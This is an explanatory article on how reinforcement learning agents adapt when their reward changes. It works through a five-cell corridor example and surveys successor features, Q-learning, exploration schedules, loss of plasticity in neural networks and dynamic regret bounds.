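# Reinforcement learning when the reward changes: learning values online versus predicting outcomes

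## What an agent has to relearn when its reward changes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns how to behave by acting and receiving numbers, called rewards, that measure how well it is doing. The agent may be a program that plays a game, a robot, or a model of an animal. In the standard formulation, the rule that produces the rewards stays fixed, but in practice it often changes. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) gives the examples of an animal, to which water is worth more when it is thirsty than when it is hungry, and a factory, which can make the same goods all year while their prices change. In both examples, the value of the outcomes changes while the world works as it did before.

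An agent can handle a change in reward in two broad ways. It can store how good each action is under the current reward and relearn those values when the reward changes, or it can learn what its actions lead to and score those outcomes with whatever reward now applies. The second approach is better as long as the agent keeps behaving as it did, but it has problems when a new reward calls for new behaviour.

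### A corridor with two exits

For example, an agent might move through a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with an exit at each end. The left exit, L, gives a reward of 4, and the right exit, R, gives a reward of 2. Nothing else gives a reward, and the episode ends when the agent leaves.

The agent's *state* is everything about its situation that affects what happens next, which in the corridor is the cell it stands in. In each state the agent has two *actions*, a step left or a step right. The *transitions* are the rules that determine the next state from the current state and action. In the corridor they are certain (a step left from cell 3 always leads to cell 2), but in general they are probabilities. The *reward specification* is the rule that assigns a number to what happens and so defines the agent's goal. It may be a formula, a set of weights or a learned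 model, and in the corridor it is just two numbers, 4 and 2. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always step left".

Later rewards count for less than early ones. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, each shrunk by a *discount* γ for every step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The corridor uses a discount factor γ of 0.9. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets such a discount as assuming a one-in-ten chance that the interaction ends at each step. Murphy illustrates the effect of the discount with a shorter corridor that has three cells and one rewarded exit. At a discount of 0, only the step that reaches the exit has any value. At 1, the agent in the middle cell has no reason to prefer the step towards the exit, since it can turn round later and collect the same reward, but at 0.9 it prefers the shorter path.

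The *value* of a policy in some state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows the policy. The *Q-value* of an action is the return it can expect if it takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards. Once the agent has the Q-values of the best policy, it only needs to pick the action with the highest Q-value.

From cell 1 a step left reaches L at once and earns the full 4. From cell 5 the same exit is five steps away, so the payment shrinks four times: 0.9⁴ × 4 = 2.62. The values of walking straight to either exit are these:

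| Starting cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk left, L pays 4 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 2.62 |
| Walk left, L pays 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Walk right, R pays 2 | 1.31 | 1.46 | 1.62 | 1.80 | 2.00 |

When the reward at exit L is 4, going left is best in all five cells, even in cell 5, next to the other exit, where going left is worth 2.62 and going right is worth 2. If the reward at L drops to 1, going right becomes best in all five cells, even in cell 1, where going right is worth 1.31 and going left is worth 1.

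It also invalidates nearly everything that an agent with stored Q-values has learned. Of its ten values, two for each cell, nine are now wrong. The exception is the step right from cell 5, which is worth 2 before and after the change. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that a local change in the environment usually means a local change in a model of it. The same change alters many stored values, because each one summarizes a long stretch of the future.

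### Value as outcomes times rewards

The corridor's transitions did not change, so relearning them would be wasteful. A little algebra separates the part of a value that is still valid from the part the agent must relearn.

The return is a sum over time: what the agent gets at step one, at step two, and so on. The same terms can be sorted by outcome. Take some outcome x, such as "leaves by L", and collect every term in which x occurs. Each of them is the reward for x times a power of the discount that depends on when x happened. Pull the reward out, average over chance, and what remains is the expected discounted number of times that x occurs. Call it M(s, a, x) for an agent that starts in state s with action a and then follows its policy. Adding up over all outcomes gives

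Q(s, a) = Σₓ M(s, a, x) × R(x)

where R(x) is the reward for x. For an agent in cell 5 that always walks left, M is 0.656 for L and 0 for R, so the Q-value of stepping left is 0.656 × 4 + 0 × 2 = 2.62. When L drops to 1, the 0.656 stands, and one multiplication gives the new value, 0.66.

*A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024) traces this result, for states that can be listed in a table, to a 1993 paper by Dayan and extends it to continuous states. An agent that has learned M for a policy can therefore evaluate that policy under a new reward without further learning.

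The identity holds only if the list of outcomes includes everything the reward depends on. If the corridor's owner starts to pay for leaving quietly, counts of exits by L and R are useless, because nobody recorded the noise. Barreto and colleagues replace states with a list of features and write the reward as a weighted sum of them. They correctly point out that this form can in principle represent any reward, since one of the features can be the reward itself, but this works only for rewards that somebody thought of beforehand.

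People seem to store forecasts of this kind. Carvalho and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Momennejad and colleagues taught participants two chains of stimuli, one ending in $10 and the other in $1. Participants then saw only the later part of each chain again, with the payoffs swapped for one group and only the links leading to them swapped for the other. Both changes made the start of the second chain the better choice. A learner that stores only values should miss both changes, because it never revisits the starting points, while one that plans step by step should catch both. A learner that stores M should catch the swapped payoffs but miss the swapped links. Participants adapted to both changes but did significantly better with the swapped payoffs, which suggests that they combine step-by-step planning with stored long-run forecasts.

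### Why the forecast depends on the policy

M describes what happens if the agent keeps to a particular policy, but a new reward may make that policy a bad one. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) objects that the best policy also changes with the reward, and that you can't straightforwardly work out the change from the stored frequencies alone. Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and call the re-scored values "a good first guess".

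In the corridor, the guess leads to the wrong choice in four of the five cells. Suppose the agent has learned M for "always step left", including what follows if it first takes one step right and then resumes walking left. When L drops to 1, the agent re-scores every action. In cell 5 it correctly chooses right, which is worth 2, over left, which is worth 0.66. In cell 4 it wrongly chooses left, which is worth 0.73. Stepping right scores only 0.59 there, because the old policy turns round in cell 5 and walks all the way back to L. The agent also wrongly goes left in cells 1, 2 and 3. It makes these mistakes even though every re-scored value is exact for the old policy.

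The agent can fix this in rounds. It first switches to the better choice in cell 5 and recomputes M for the new policy. Stepping right from cell 4 now leads on to R, so the agent switches to stepping right there too. The next round changes cell 3, and correcting the whole corridor takes five rounds. If the agent had also stored the forecast for "always step right", it could have compared the two policies immediately and chosen correctly in every cell.

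This is *policy dependence*: any forecast more than one step ahead depends on how the agent will behave in between, however the agent obtained the forecast. One-step forecasts don't depend on the policy. For example, moving left from cell 3 leads to cell 2 under every policy and every reward. But an agent that has only these one-step forecasts (a *world model*) has to chain them together into a plan whenever the reward changes, which takes more computation but less relearning.

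### What a method predicts and what it trains on

An agent can predict values, which include the reward, or outcomes, which do not. How it learns these predictions is a separate choice, though the two choices are easy to confuse.

In *Monte Carlo estimation*, the agent acts until the episode ends, adds up the rewards it received, and moves its prediction towards that total. In *bootstrapping*, the agent trains a prediction on its own later prediction instead of on the final result. It takes one step, adds the reward it received to its current estimate of what will follow, and uses the sum as the target. Q-learning, the best-known method for learning the Q-values of the best policy from single steps of experience, uses bootstrapping.

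Outcome predictions can also be learned either by bootstrapping or by waiting to observe the outcomes. *Successor features*, which predict the discounted sum of future features under a policy, are usually learned by bootstrapping. Carvalho and colleagues show that their update rule is the same as the one for Q-values under a given policy, with a feature in place of the reward. Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2016), in *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future*, train on observed outcomes instead. Their agent plays the shooting game Doom, records how its health, ammunition and kills have changed some steps later, and fits a network to those changes by ordinary regression. To act, it multiplies the predicted changes by a set of goal weights and takes the action with the best score.

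| | Trains on its own later estimates | Trains on observed results |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicts a scalar value** | Q-learning | Monte Carlo values |
| **Predicts outcomes** | Successor features | Direct outcome regression |

The columns and rows are not sharply divided. Murphy describes methods that use the observed rewards for several steps and bootstrap the rest, so the columns are two ends of a scale. Barreto and colleagues note that any reinforcement learning method could in principle learn successor features, so these are in the left column more by custom than by necessity. The rows overlap too, because, as Dosovitskiy and Koltun note, a scalar reward is just one more measurement and exponential discounting is one possible choice of goal weights.

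Whether a prediction remains usable after the reward changes depends on what it predicts (the table's row), not on how it is trained (the column). Monte Carlo values are trained by regression on observed results, as the Doom agent's forecasts are, but they go stale just as Q-values do because they include the old reward. Successor features remain usable even though they are trained by bootstrapping, as Q-values are. The training method mainly affects how much experience training takes and how stable it is.

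Policy dependence affects all four cells. The Doom agent's network takes both the image and the goal as inputs, so its forecasts can differ between goals that would lead the agent to behave differently. This helps to the extent that training covered a range of goals.

### Three ways a reward can change

What the agent has to relearn also depends on what it finds out about the change. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that must adapt to a changing environment with their parameters frozen. It classifies a change by what changes, how it unfolds over time and how visible it is. When the reward changes but the transitions stay fixed, three cases cover most situations.

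In the first case, somebody announces the new reward as a formula or a set of weights, such as "L now gives a reward of 1." An agent with successor features puts in the new weights and recomputes its action values. The Doom agent takes a new goal vector. An agent with a world model can plan once it has a reward function it can apply to simulated states. Q-learning and Monte Carlo agents can't put a formula directly into their learned values. They can use the announcement only if they have kept their past experience and can recompute the rewards in it (*relabelling*), or if they can practise in a simulator.

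In the second case the change is unannounced, and the agent can detect it only from the rewards it receives. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has been earning 10 points for touching a certain object and is then punished for the same touch. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formally defines the setting as one in which transitions stay fixed, the reward is constant between shifts, and a shift may alter the reward at a single state. The corridor's drop from 4 to 1 is such a shift. Q-learning needs no extra step here, because it always learns about the reward only from the rewards it receives. Outcome predictors need the new weights, which Barreto and colleagues estimate by regressing the observed rewards on the features, an ordinary supervised learning problem. In the corridor one visit to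 L would be enough, but the agent has to make that visit. If the unannounced change were instead a rise at R from 2 to 7, going right would be best in every cell, but an agent that always walked left would keep collecting its 4 and never discover the change, whichever method it used.

The two cases are easy to confuse when reading experiments. A test that gives one method the new weights and leaves another to learn them from rewards compares the information each method has as much as the methods themselves. Run and Ding make a related complaint about benchmarks that clearly label every change, because success on them mostly shows that the agent can use the label.

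The third case is drift, in which the reward keeps changing by small amounts. If someone publishes each new figure, as with prices, drift is just a series of announced changes. Otherwise, no single observation marks a break, and the agent has to decide how fast to discount old evidence. Discounting it slowly makes the estimates lag, while discounting it quickly makes them fluctuate if rewards are noisy. Under drift, values can also change well before choices do. Suppose L falls gradually from 4 to 1. The value of walking left changes immediately in every cell, but no choice changes until L falls below 3.05, when cell 5 switches to right. Cell 4 switches at 2.47, cell 3 at 2, cell 2 at 1.62, and cell 1 at 1.31. For the first third of the decline, an agent that kept its old values would choose the correct direction every time, even though nearly all of those values would be wrong.

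## How Q-learning unlearns an old reward

Q-learning corrects one stored Q-value after each step. If the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the bootstrapped part, the highest value stored for any action in the next state, discounted by one step. Adding r gives the *target*. The bracket is the target minus the stored value, called the *temporal-difference error*. The *learning rate* α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the agent closes in each update. If the step ends the episode, there is no next state and the target is just r.

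After the reward changes, r is the only part of the update that reflects the new reward. The rest comes from values the agent learned under the old reward.

### Draining the corridor

Suppose Q-learning has found the correct values for the corridor with L at 4 and R at 2, including the values of actions it never chooses. Stepping right in cell 1, for example, is worth 3.24, because the agent can turn round in cell 2 and still collect the 4. Then L drops to 1 without warning. The learning rate is 0.5, each episode starts in cell 3, and the agent always takes the action with the highest stored value.

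In the first episode, the agent walks left three times. The first two steps change nothing, since the stored values are still consistent with each other. The third step gives a reward of 1 instead of 4, so the value of going left in cell 1 falls to 4 + 0.5 × (1 − 4) = 2.5. That is less than the 3.24 stored for going right, so the agent will go right, away from the exit, the next time it is in cell 1. The 3.24 is also out of date, because it depends entirely on the old reward of 4.

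In the second episode the agent steps left from cell 2 into cell 1, where the highest stored value is now the stale 3.24. The target is 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92, so the value of going left in cell 2 falls only from 3.6 to 3.26. The agent then turns back towards cell 2, and the next update uses the new 3.26 to lower the 3.24 to 3.09. Each value is now updated from the other, so they fall only because the discount makes each target a tenth lower than the value it is based on.

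The table gives the highest stored value in each cell and the direction it favours.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drop | 4.00 ← | 3.60 ← | 3.24 ← | 2.92 ← | 2.62 ← |
| After episode 1 (3 steps, leaves by L) | 3.24 → | 3.60 ← | 3.24 ← | 2.92 ← | 2.62 ← |
| After episode 2 (25 steps, leaves by L) | 2.49 → | 2.49 → | 2.50 → | 2.47 ← | 2.62 ← |
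| After episode 3 (43 steps, leaves by R) | 1.85 → | 1.86 ← | 1.88 ← | 1.89 ← | 2.00 → |
| After episode 4 (9 steps, leaves by L) | 1.75 → | 1.73 → | 1.76 → | 1.85 → | 2.00 → |
| Correct values | 1.31 → | 1.46 → | 1.62 → | 1.80 → | 2.00 → |

The second episode lasts 25 steps because the agent moves back and forth until the stale values have fallen to about 2.5, and then it leaves by L again. The third is even longer because the stale value of going left in cell 5 has to fall below 2 before the agent will take the exit next to it. After four episodes and 80 steps, the agent prefers going right everywhere, though the value in cell 1 is still a third too high.

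Stale values fall more slowly when the discount is closer to 1. At 0.99, each pass removes only a hundredth of the value, and at 1 the stale values never fall. Every target inside the corridor would then stay at 4, and a greedy agent that had once received less reward than predicted at L would move back and forth forever.

Anand and Precup (2026), in *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, ran almost the same experiment. Their chain has seven states, with rewards of 1 and 0.1 at its two ends. The rewards swap every 50 episodes while the transitions stay fixed. Ordinary Q-learning was slow to overcome its old values, but a version that wiped its weights at every swap did worst of all, so in this test the old values were still a better starting point than none.

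Their own method adds together two estimates, a "permanent" one that changes slowly and a "transient" one that learns fast and starts from zero after each swap. It readjusted within five episodes, partly because it was given the times of the swaps and its transient part used a single input, fixed throughout, that depended on where the reward lay in the first task. A variant whose two parts both used all the inputs adapted only slightly more slowly after the swaps, but it failed to learn a useful policy in the first 50 episodes.

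### A reward that rises where the agent no longer goes

Suppose L stays at 4 and R rises from 2 to 8, so that going right is worth 5.25 even in cell 1. As with the earlier rise to 7, an agent that always walks left never finds out, because each exit through L gives the 4 it expects and the error is zero. Starting it in cell 5 wouldn't help. It would still go left, because its stored value there is 2.62 for going left and 2 for going right.

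When the reward on its usual route falls, the agent experiences the change and has to unlearn the old value. But it can't learn about a reward that has risen elsewhere until it tries an action that looks worse.

Most Q-learning agents do this by acting at random with some probability ε. With ε at 0.1, an agent in cell 3 steps right against its preference one time in twenty, so it walks straight to R about once in 8,000 episodes. With ε at 1, it does so once in eight episodes. The first visit raises the stored value of exit R from 2 to 5, which immediately changes the agent's preferred action in cell 5. In cells 3 and 4, its preferred action is still left until it has tried going right there again too.

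Designers commonly start the exploration rate ε high and lower it during training, because random actions are wasteful once the agent knows the best policy. If ε reaches zero, the agent never discovers that the reward for an action it no longer takes has risen. The classical proof that Q-learning finds the best policy also requires a learning rate that shrinks towards zero, but it assumes a fixed environment. *Empirical evaluation of a Q-Learning Algorithm for Model-free Autonomous Soaring* (2017) makes this point about a glider whose sources of lift move and change strength, and concludes that the agent must never stop exploring.

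The learning rate sets how fast the agent discounts old evidence, so it involves the same trade-off between lag and noise as drift does. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) interprets it as how strongly the agent believes that the latest reward reflects the underlying reward structure. A rate of 1 would have corrected the value of exit L in one visit. An agent that averages all past rewards, which amounts to a rate of 1/n on the nth visit, barely reacts. After 1,000 rewards of 4, it would need 2,000 rewards of 1 to bring the average down to 2.

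*Temporal Difference Updating without a Learning Rate* (2008) measured this trade-off in an environment that switched every 5,000 steps. When the algorithm forgot old observations too fast, it adapted quickly after each switch but then performed poorly until the next one. When it forgot them too slowly, it performed poorly just after each switch.

de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026), in *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, show what a fixed schedule does when the goal moves. Their agent starts in the middle of a 9-by-9 grid, and every 300 episodes a reward of 100 moves to the opposite corner. For the agent this is a fall where it goes and a rise where it doesn't. The baseline used a learning rate of 0.1 and an exploration rate that decayed once and never recovered. It needed 256 episodes to adapt to the first move and failed to adapt to the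 later ones within their 300 episodes.

Their alternative tracks the total reward per episode, resets exploration to its maximum when that total shifts, and raises the learning rate when errors are large. It took 136, 175 and 168 episodes to adapt to the first three moves. Because the method changes exploration and learning rate together, we can't tell from the result how much each contributed.

In a simulated traffic junction, a detector like this missed a second change because the new rewards lay within the range it had already recorded. In the corridor, if R rises to 8 while the agent keeps collecting 4 at L, the agent's totals don't change, so no detector that uses only those totals can detect the rise. Some algorithms with provable guarantees restart the learner on a schedule, which avoids the need to detect a change.

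Another remedy is to let old values fade. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-sampled Value Decay*, add a second update that picks states at random, whether or not the agent has visited them lately, and pulls their values towards a baseline b:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + ηb

where η is the forgetting rate. If the agent never returns to a state, its values end up at b. The choice of b decides which problem this solves. In the corridor, a baseline of 0 would speed up the drain after L falls, but it would also lower the value of R and make a rise there even harder to find. A baseline above 4 would make neglected exits look attractive and send the agent to check them.

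Störck and colleagues tested the method in six changing environments. The reward flipped in three of them, for example between two landing pads, and the dynamics drifted in the other three. Forgetting improved on the underlying algorithm in all six. It had the best average rank among the methods compared, but its lead wasn't statistically significant. The method requires a way to generate valid states at random, which is hard when states are images.

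### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Some reward changes require no new behaviour. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number c multiplies every Q-value by c, so the ranking of actions stays the same. A course page from Dublin City University proves this and shows that adding a constant to every reward raises all Q-values by the same amount. The second result assumes that the rewards never stop. In the corridor, where leaving ends the episode, if the agent got an extra reward of 1 per step, pacing up and down for ever would be worth 10, twice what it gets by leaving through L from cell 1.

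The best policy can change even if the rewards stay in the same order. If L falls from 4 to 3, it is still larger than R, but in cell 5 the agent should now go right. According to the Dublin page, when there are three or more levels of reward (here L, R and nothing), changing one of them can change the best policy.

A less obvious harmless change is *potential-based shaping*. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and add the difference in potential to the reward for each step:

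r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, the potential of each state the agent passes through is added once and subtracted one step later. These terms cancel after discounting, leaving only the starting state's term. The new Q-values are therefore Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The values of all actions in a state fall by the same amount, so the best action does not change.

For example, if cell 5 has a potential of 1 and all other states have 0, the agent gets an extra 0.9 for entering cell 5 and loses 1 for leaving it. Stepping in and out gains nothing, because the loss comes one step later and is worth exactly 0.9 after discounting. With a plain bonus of 0.9 for entering and no penalty for leaving, an agent in cell 4 could earn about 4.74 by stepping in and out forever, more than from either exit.

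The result holds only if the potential depends on the state alone and stays the same over time, and the formula uses the agent's discount. Exits must have a potential of zero, or the shaping would add a real reward for choosing one exit over another. In tasks that never end, the potential must be bounded.

Anand and Precup (2023), in *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same formula in their analysis of an earlier version of their two-part method. For a fixed policy, the transient part learns the values of a task whose reward is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the permanent estimate. V thus acts as a potential, and the transient part learns only the difference between the policy's true values and V.

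A reward change that leaves the best policy the same can still disrupt a Q-learning agent that isn't told about it. If both of the corridor's rewards are halved, to 2 and 1, the best policy is still to go left everywhere. But the first visit to L lowers its stored value from 4 to 3, which is less than the stale 3.24 for turning round, so the agent starts pacing again. An agent that knew the rewards had been halved could halve every value in its table and carry on as before.

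### When a neural network stores the values

A table is impractical when states are images, so *deep Q-networks* (DQN) use a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a value for each action. This changes relearning in several ways.

DQN computes its targets with a *target network*, a frozen copy of the main network that it refreshes only occasionally. The copy stops the targets from shifting after every update, but it also delays the effect of a new reward. A lower value in cell 1 can't affect the target for cell 2 until the next refresh. Even if the network fitted every target perfectly, it would need eleven rounds of fitting and copying to correct every cell's value after the corridor's drop from 4 to 1.

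DQN also trains on a *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions. If half of the stored exits through L still have the old reward of 4, the network learns a value of about 2.5, however long it trains. In Anand and Precup's 2023 experiments, a large buffer made adaptation worse in a grid world where the rewards for collecting objects changed every 150,000 steps. Relabelling the stored rewards would remove this problem when the agent knows the new reward specification.

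Finally, all states share the same weights, so correcting one value also changes others. This can help if similar states need similar corrections, but it can also do harm. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes a cycle in which unintended changes to values cause unintended changes to the policy, and vice versa, biasing later updates.

Anand and Precup found a related problem when they gave DQN a separate output layer for each version of the reward and indicated which version applied. DQN still did worse than their method, which did not get this information. While one output layer was in use, the shared layers beneath it kept changing, so the other output layers no longer matched them. Anand and Precup note that the result might be different if the shared layers were trained first and then frozen.

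### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A network that has trained for a long time can also become slower to learn anything new. This *loss of plasticity* is a separate problem from stale values, since correcting every stored value would not fix it.

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Rainbow, an improved DQN, on a repeating sequence of Atari games with 20 million frames per visit. Each switch changed the images and dynamics as well as the reward. Rainbow usually learned more slowly and ended with a lower score each time it returned to a game. By its tenth visit to Alien, its weights changed only 20% as much as on the first visit, although its errors were large. For an agent that played Alien without interruption, the figure was 75%.

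The immediate cause was that fewer than 1% of the network's units still produced any output. Each unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and it then passes no learning signal back. Abbas and colleagues gave each unit a partner that receives the same input with its sign reversed, so that one of the two is almost always active. With this change, the agent learned each of five games at least as well on later visits as on the first, although it still forgot each game between visits.

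Milder changes did less harm. When Abbas and colleagues switched between modes of a single game, which mostly altered the dynamics, only one of three games showed clear loss.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found the same effect without any rewards. They trained networks to tell two kinds of image apart, then two others, and so on. Accuracy reached 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it was close to or below that of a simple linear model. They also used PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk. They varied the dynamics by changing the floor's friction every 2 million steps, and performance got worse with successive changes. Even when the friction stayed constant, performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the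 robot was failing in every episode.

Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, keeps replacing the network's least useful units. It scores each unit by the size of its output times the size of its outgoing weights, averaged over time. At a very low rate, it gives the lowest-scoring units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so that the new units don't disturb what the network already computes. New units can't be replaced until they have had time to become useful. In one image experiment, this method replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates. Combined with a small penalty on large weights, it left PPO with little or no loss of plasticity when friction changed, and the robot kept improving for all 50 million steps when friction was constant.

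A cruder option is to periodically reset some or all of the network and retrain it from the replay buffer. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this on tasks that didn't change. On an easy running task, performance dipped after each reset and recovered within a few thousand steps. On two harder tasks, the agent went on to exceed its earlier performance. But if the reward has just changed, the buffer is full of old rewards, and a reset network will relearn them. This may partly explain why Störck and colleagues' forgetting method beat resets in all six of their environments.

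*AltNet* (2025) lists several things that accompany plasticity loss, such as inactive units and growing weights, but says that the precise cause is unknown. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, varied the noise in observations and actions on three control tasks, with the reward fixed. They found that resets alone worked better than resets combined with layer normalization, a common way of stabilizing networks. In the hardest noisy settings, the main problem was unstable bootstrapping rather than a gradual loss of plasticity. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that the spread of the random actions PPO uses to explore significantly affects how much plasticity it loses.

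Few experiments change only the reward, so it is unclear how much of this applies in that case. Even *Plasticine* (2025), a benchmark built to study plasticity, changes either the visual appearance of a task or the whole task. Abrupt switches may also exaggerate plasticity loss. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that networks can keep their plasticity when the environment changes gradually, so agents whose reward drifts may be less affected.

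The closest test comes from Anand and Precup's 2026 paper. Their agent received photographs representing five states, and every 100,000 steps a different action became the rewarded one. The rewarded action was also the one that usually moved the agent to another state, so the dynamics changed too. A deep Q-learning agent recovered slowly after each switch, and adding continual backpropagation made no difference. Their two-part method, which used a lookup table as its fast component, adapted quickly. In a separate test, it also adapted faster than agents that reset their networks and were given the exact time of the switch. But the main experiment had only five switches, and Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss may not appear over a small number of tasks. The slow agent had probably lost little plasticity and spent most of the delay unlearning old values.

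## What theory says about adapting to a changing reward

The experiments so far show how long particular agents took to recover in particular environments. Theorists have asked how much even the best possible agent must lose when its reward changes.

### Dynamic regret

The usual measure is *dynamic regret*, the reward an agent loses relative to one that always follows the best policy for the current reward. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, define it for an agent that plays M episodes of H steps each:

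dynamic regret = Σₘ [ V*ₘ(sₘ) − Vₘ(sₘ) ]

Here sₘ is the starting state of episode m, V*ₘ is the value of the best policy for that episode, and Vₘ is the value of the policy the agent follows. The total number of steps is T = MH. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are not discounted.

We can apply the same measure to the corridor, keeping its discount. After L dropped from 4 to 1, the Q-learning agent took four episodes to prefer going right everywhere. The best policy would have earned 1.62 in each episode, or 6.48 in total. The agent earned 0.81, 0.08, 0.02 and 0.43, so its dynamic regret was about 5.1.

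The older measure, *static regret*, compares the agent with the single policy that would have done best over all episodes. Suppose L gives 4 in half of the episodes and 1 in the other half, while R always gives 2. From cell 3, always walking left earns 2.03 on average and always walking right earns 1.62. An agent that always walks left therefore has no static regret. But in every episode in which L gives 1, it earns 0.81 less than it would by walking right, and dynamic regret counts that loss.

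### Why the total change needs a limit

If a coin toss before each episode decided which exit paid, and nobody told the agent the result, its past experience would be worthless. Any guarantee therefore has to assume some limit on how much the environment changes. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, use a *variation budget*, which caps the sum of all changes but not their number or timing. Mao and colleagues write the reward part as

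Δᵣ = Σₘ Σₕ maxₛ,ₐ | rₘ₊₁,ₕ(s, a) − rₘ,ₕ(s, a) |

where h runs over the steps of an episode. A similar sum, Δₚ, covers changes in the transition probabilities, and Δ is the total of the two. A fall at L from 4 to 1 uses the same amount of budget whether it happens at once or in 300 small steps. Only the largest change at each moment counts, so if R rises by 3 just as L falls by 3, the rise is free.

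Besbes and colleagues study *bandits*, problems with a single state in which the agent repeatedly picks one of K actions. They prove that with a budget of V over T rounds, any agent's worst-case regret is at least of order (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

In a rough version of the argument, the rounds are divided into equal batches. In each batch, one randomly chosen action has an average reward of ½ + ε and the others have an average of ½. Because the rewards are noisy, finding the best action takes about K/ε² rounds. If each batch is about that long, the agent spends most of it not knowing which action is best, and then the next batch makes what it learned useless. It therefore loses about ε per round, or εT in total. There are about ε²T/K batches, and each switch uses ε of the budget V, so V = ε³T/K. Solving for ε gives (KV/T)^(1/3), and substituting this into the total loss εT gives the bound.

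If the budget grows in proportion to T, so does the regret, and the agent's average regret per round never shrinks. With a fixed reward, known methods keep the total regret to the order of √T.

Only the rewards change in this construction, and there are no transitions to learn. An agent that perfectly predicted the outcomes of its actions would therefore lose just as much, because it still wouldn't know the current reward. The bound applies only to unannounced changes, since an agent told the better action at the start of each batch would lose nothing.

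### RestartQ-UCB

Mao and colleagues designed RestartQ-UCB, a version of Q-learning whose dynamic regret is close to the smallest possible. It divides the episodes into D equal *epochs* and learns from scratch in each one.

At the start of an epoch, the agent sets every Q-value for step h to H − h + 1, the most it could earn in the remaining steps. It then always takes the action with the highest Q-value. An action it hasn't tried keeps this maximum value, so the agent explores without acting at random. This lets the agent discover a rise in reward at an exit it no longer visits. After a restart, R's value is back at the maximum, so the agent tries R again.

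The agent counts its visits to each combination of state, action and step, and groups them into stages. The first stage lasts H visits, and each later one is longer by a factor of about 1 + 1/H. At the end of a stage, the agent makes one update:

Q ← min( average reward + average value of the next state + bonus, Q )

The averages cover only the visits in that stage, so they exclude earlier visits, when the estimate of the next state's value was less accurate. The update still bootstraps, as ordinary Q-learning does. Within an epoch, Q-values never rise.

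The bonus keeps the value estimates from falling too far. In the simpler version of the algorithm it is roughly H√(ι/n), where n is the number of visits in the stage and ι depends on how much confidence the designer wants. This covers the error that an average of n noisy samples might contain, so a promising action doesn't look bad after a few unlucky tries. Mao and colleagues first add a second bonus for changes during the epoch, but then show that the agent doesn't need it, because it raises all values by the same amount and so doesn't affect which action looks best.

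At the end of each epoch, the agent erases all its Q-values and counts. Frequent restarts waste time on relearning, but infrequent ones leave the agent with outdated values. Ignoring powers of H, the agent loses about √(SATD) reward in total to relearning, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions, and about TΔ/D to changes within epochs. The two losses balance when D is about (TΔ²/SA)^(1/3).

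With a sharper bonus, the dynamic regret is, with high probability and apart from logarithmic factors, at most of the order of

S^(1/3) A^(1/3) Δ^(1/3) H T^(2/3)

The bound doubles with eight times as many states or eight times as much total change. It quadruples if the algorithm runs eight times as long with the same total change, so the bound on the average loss per step halves. Mao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a better order than S^(1/3) A^(1/3) Δ^(1/3) H^(2/3) T^(2/3), which is smaller than the bound by a factor of only H^(1/3).

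The bound holds only for long runs. The version of the algorithm with the sharper bound first learns a rough reference value for each state, which takes some multiple of SAH⁶ visits. With five states, five actions and five steps, SAH⁶ is 390,625. In simulations of an abruptly changing task, RestartQ-UCB earned 1.36 times as much reward as the same method without restarts.

Choosing D also requires knowing Δ in advance. If the designer doesn't know it, the agent can try different restart rates and treat the choice among them as a bandit problem, but this adds a term of order H^(3/4) T^(3/4) to the bound. Mao and colleagues note that a 2021 method by Wei and Luo keeps the T^(2/3) rate when Δ is unknown. Its bound grows faster with H, and it has to maintain many copies of the learner.

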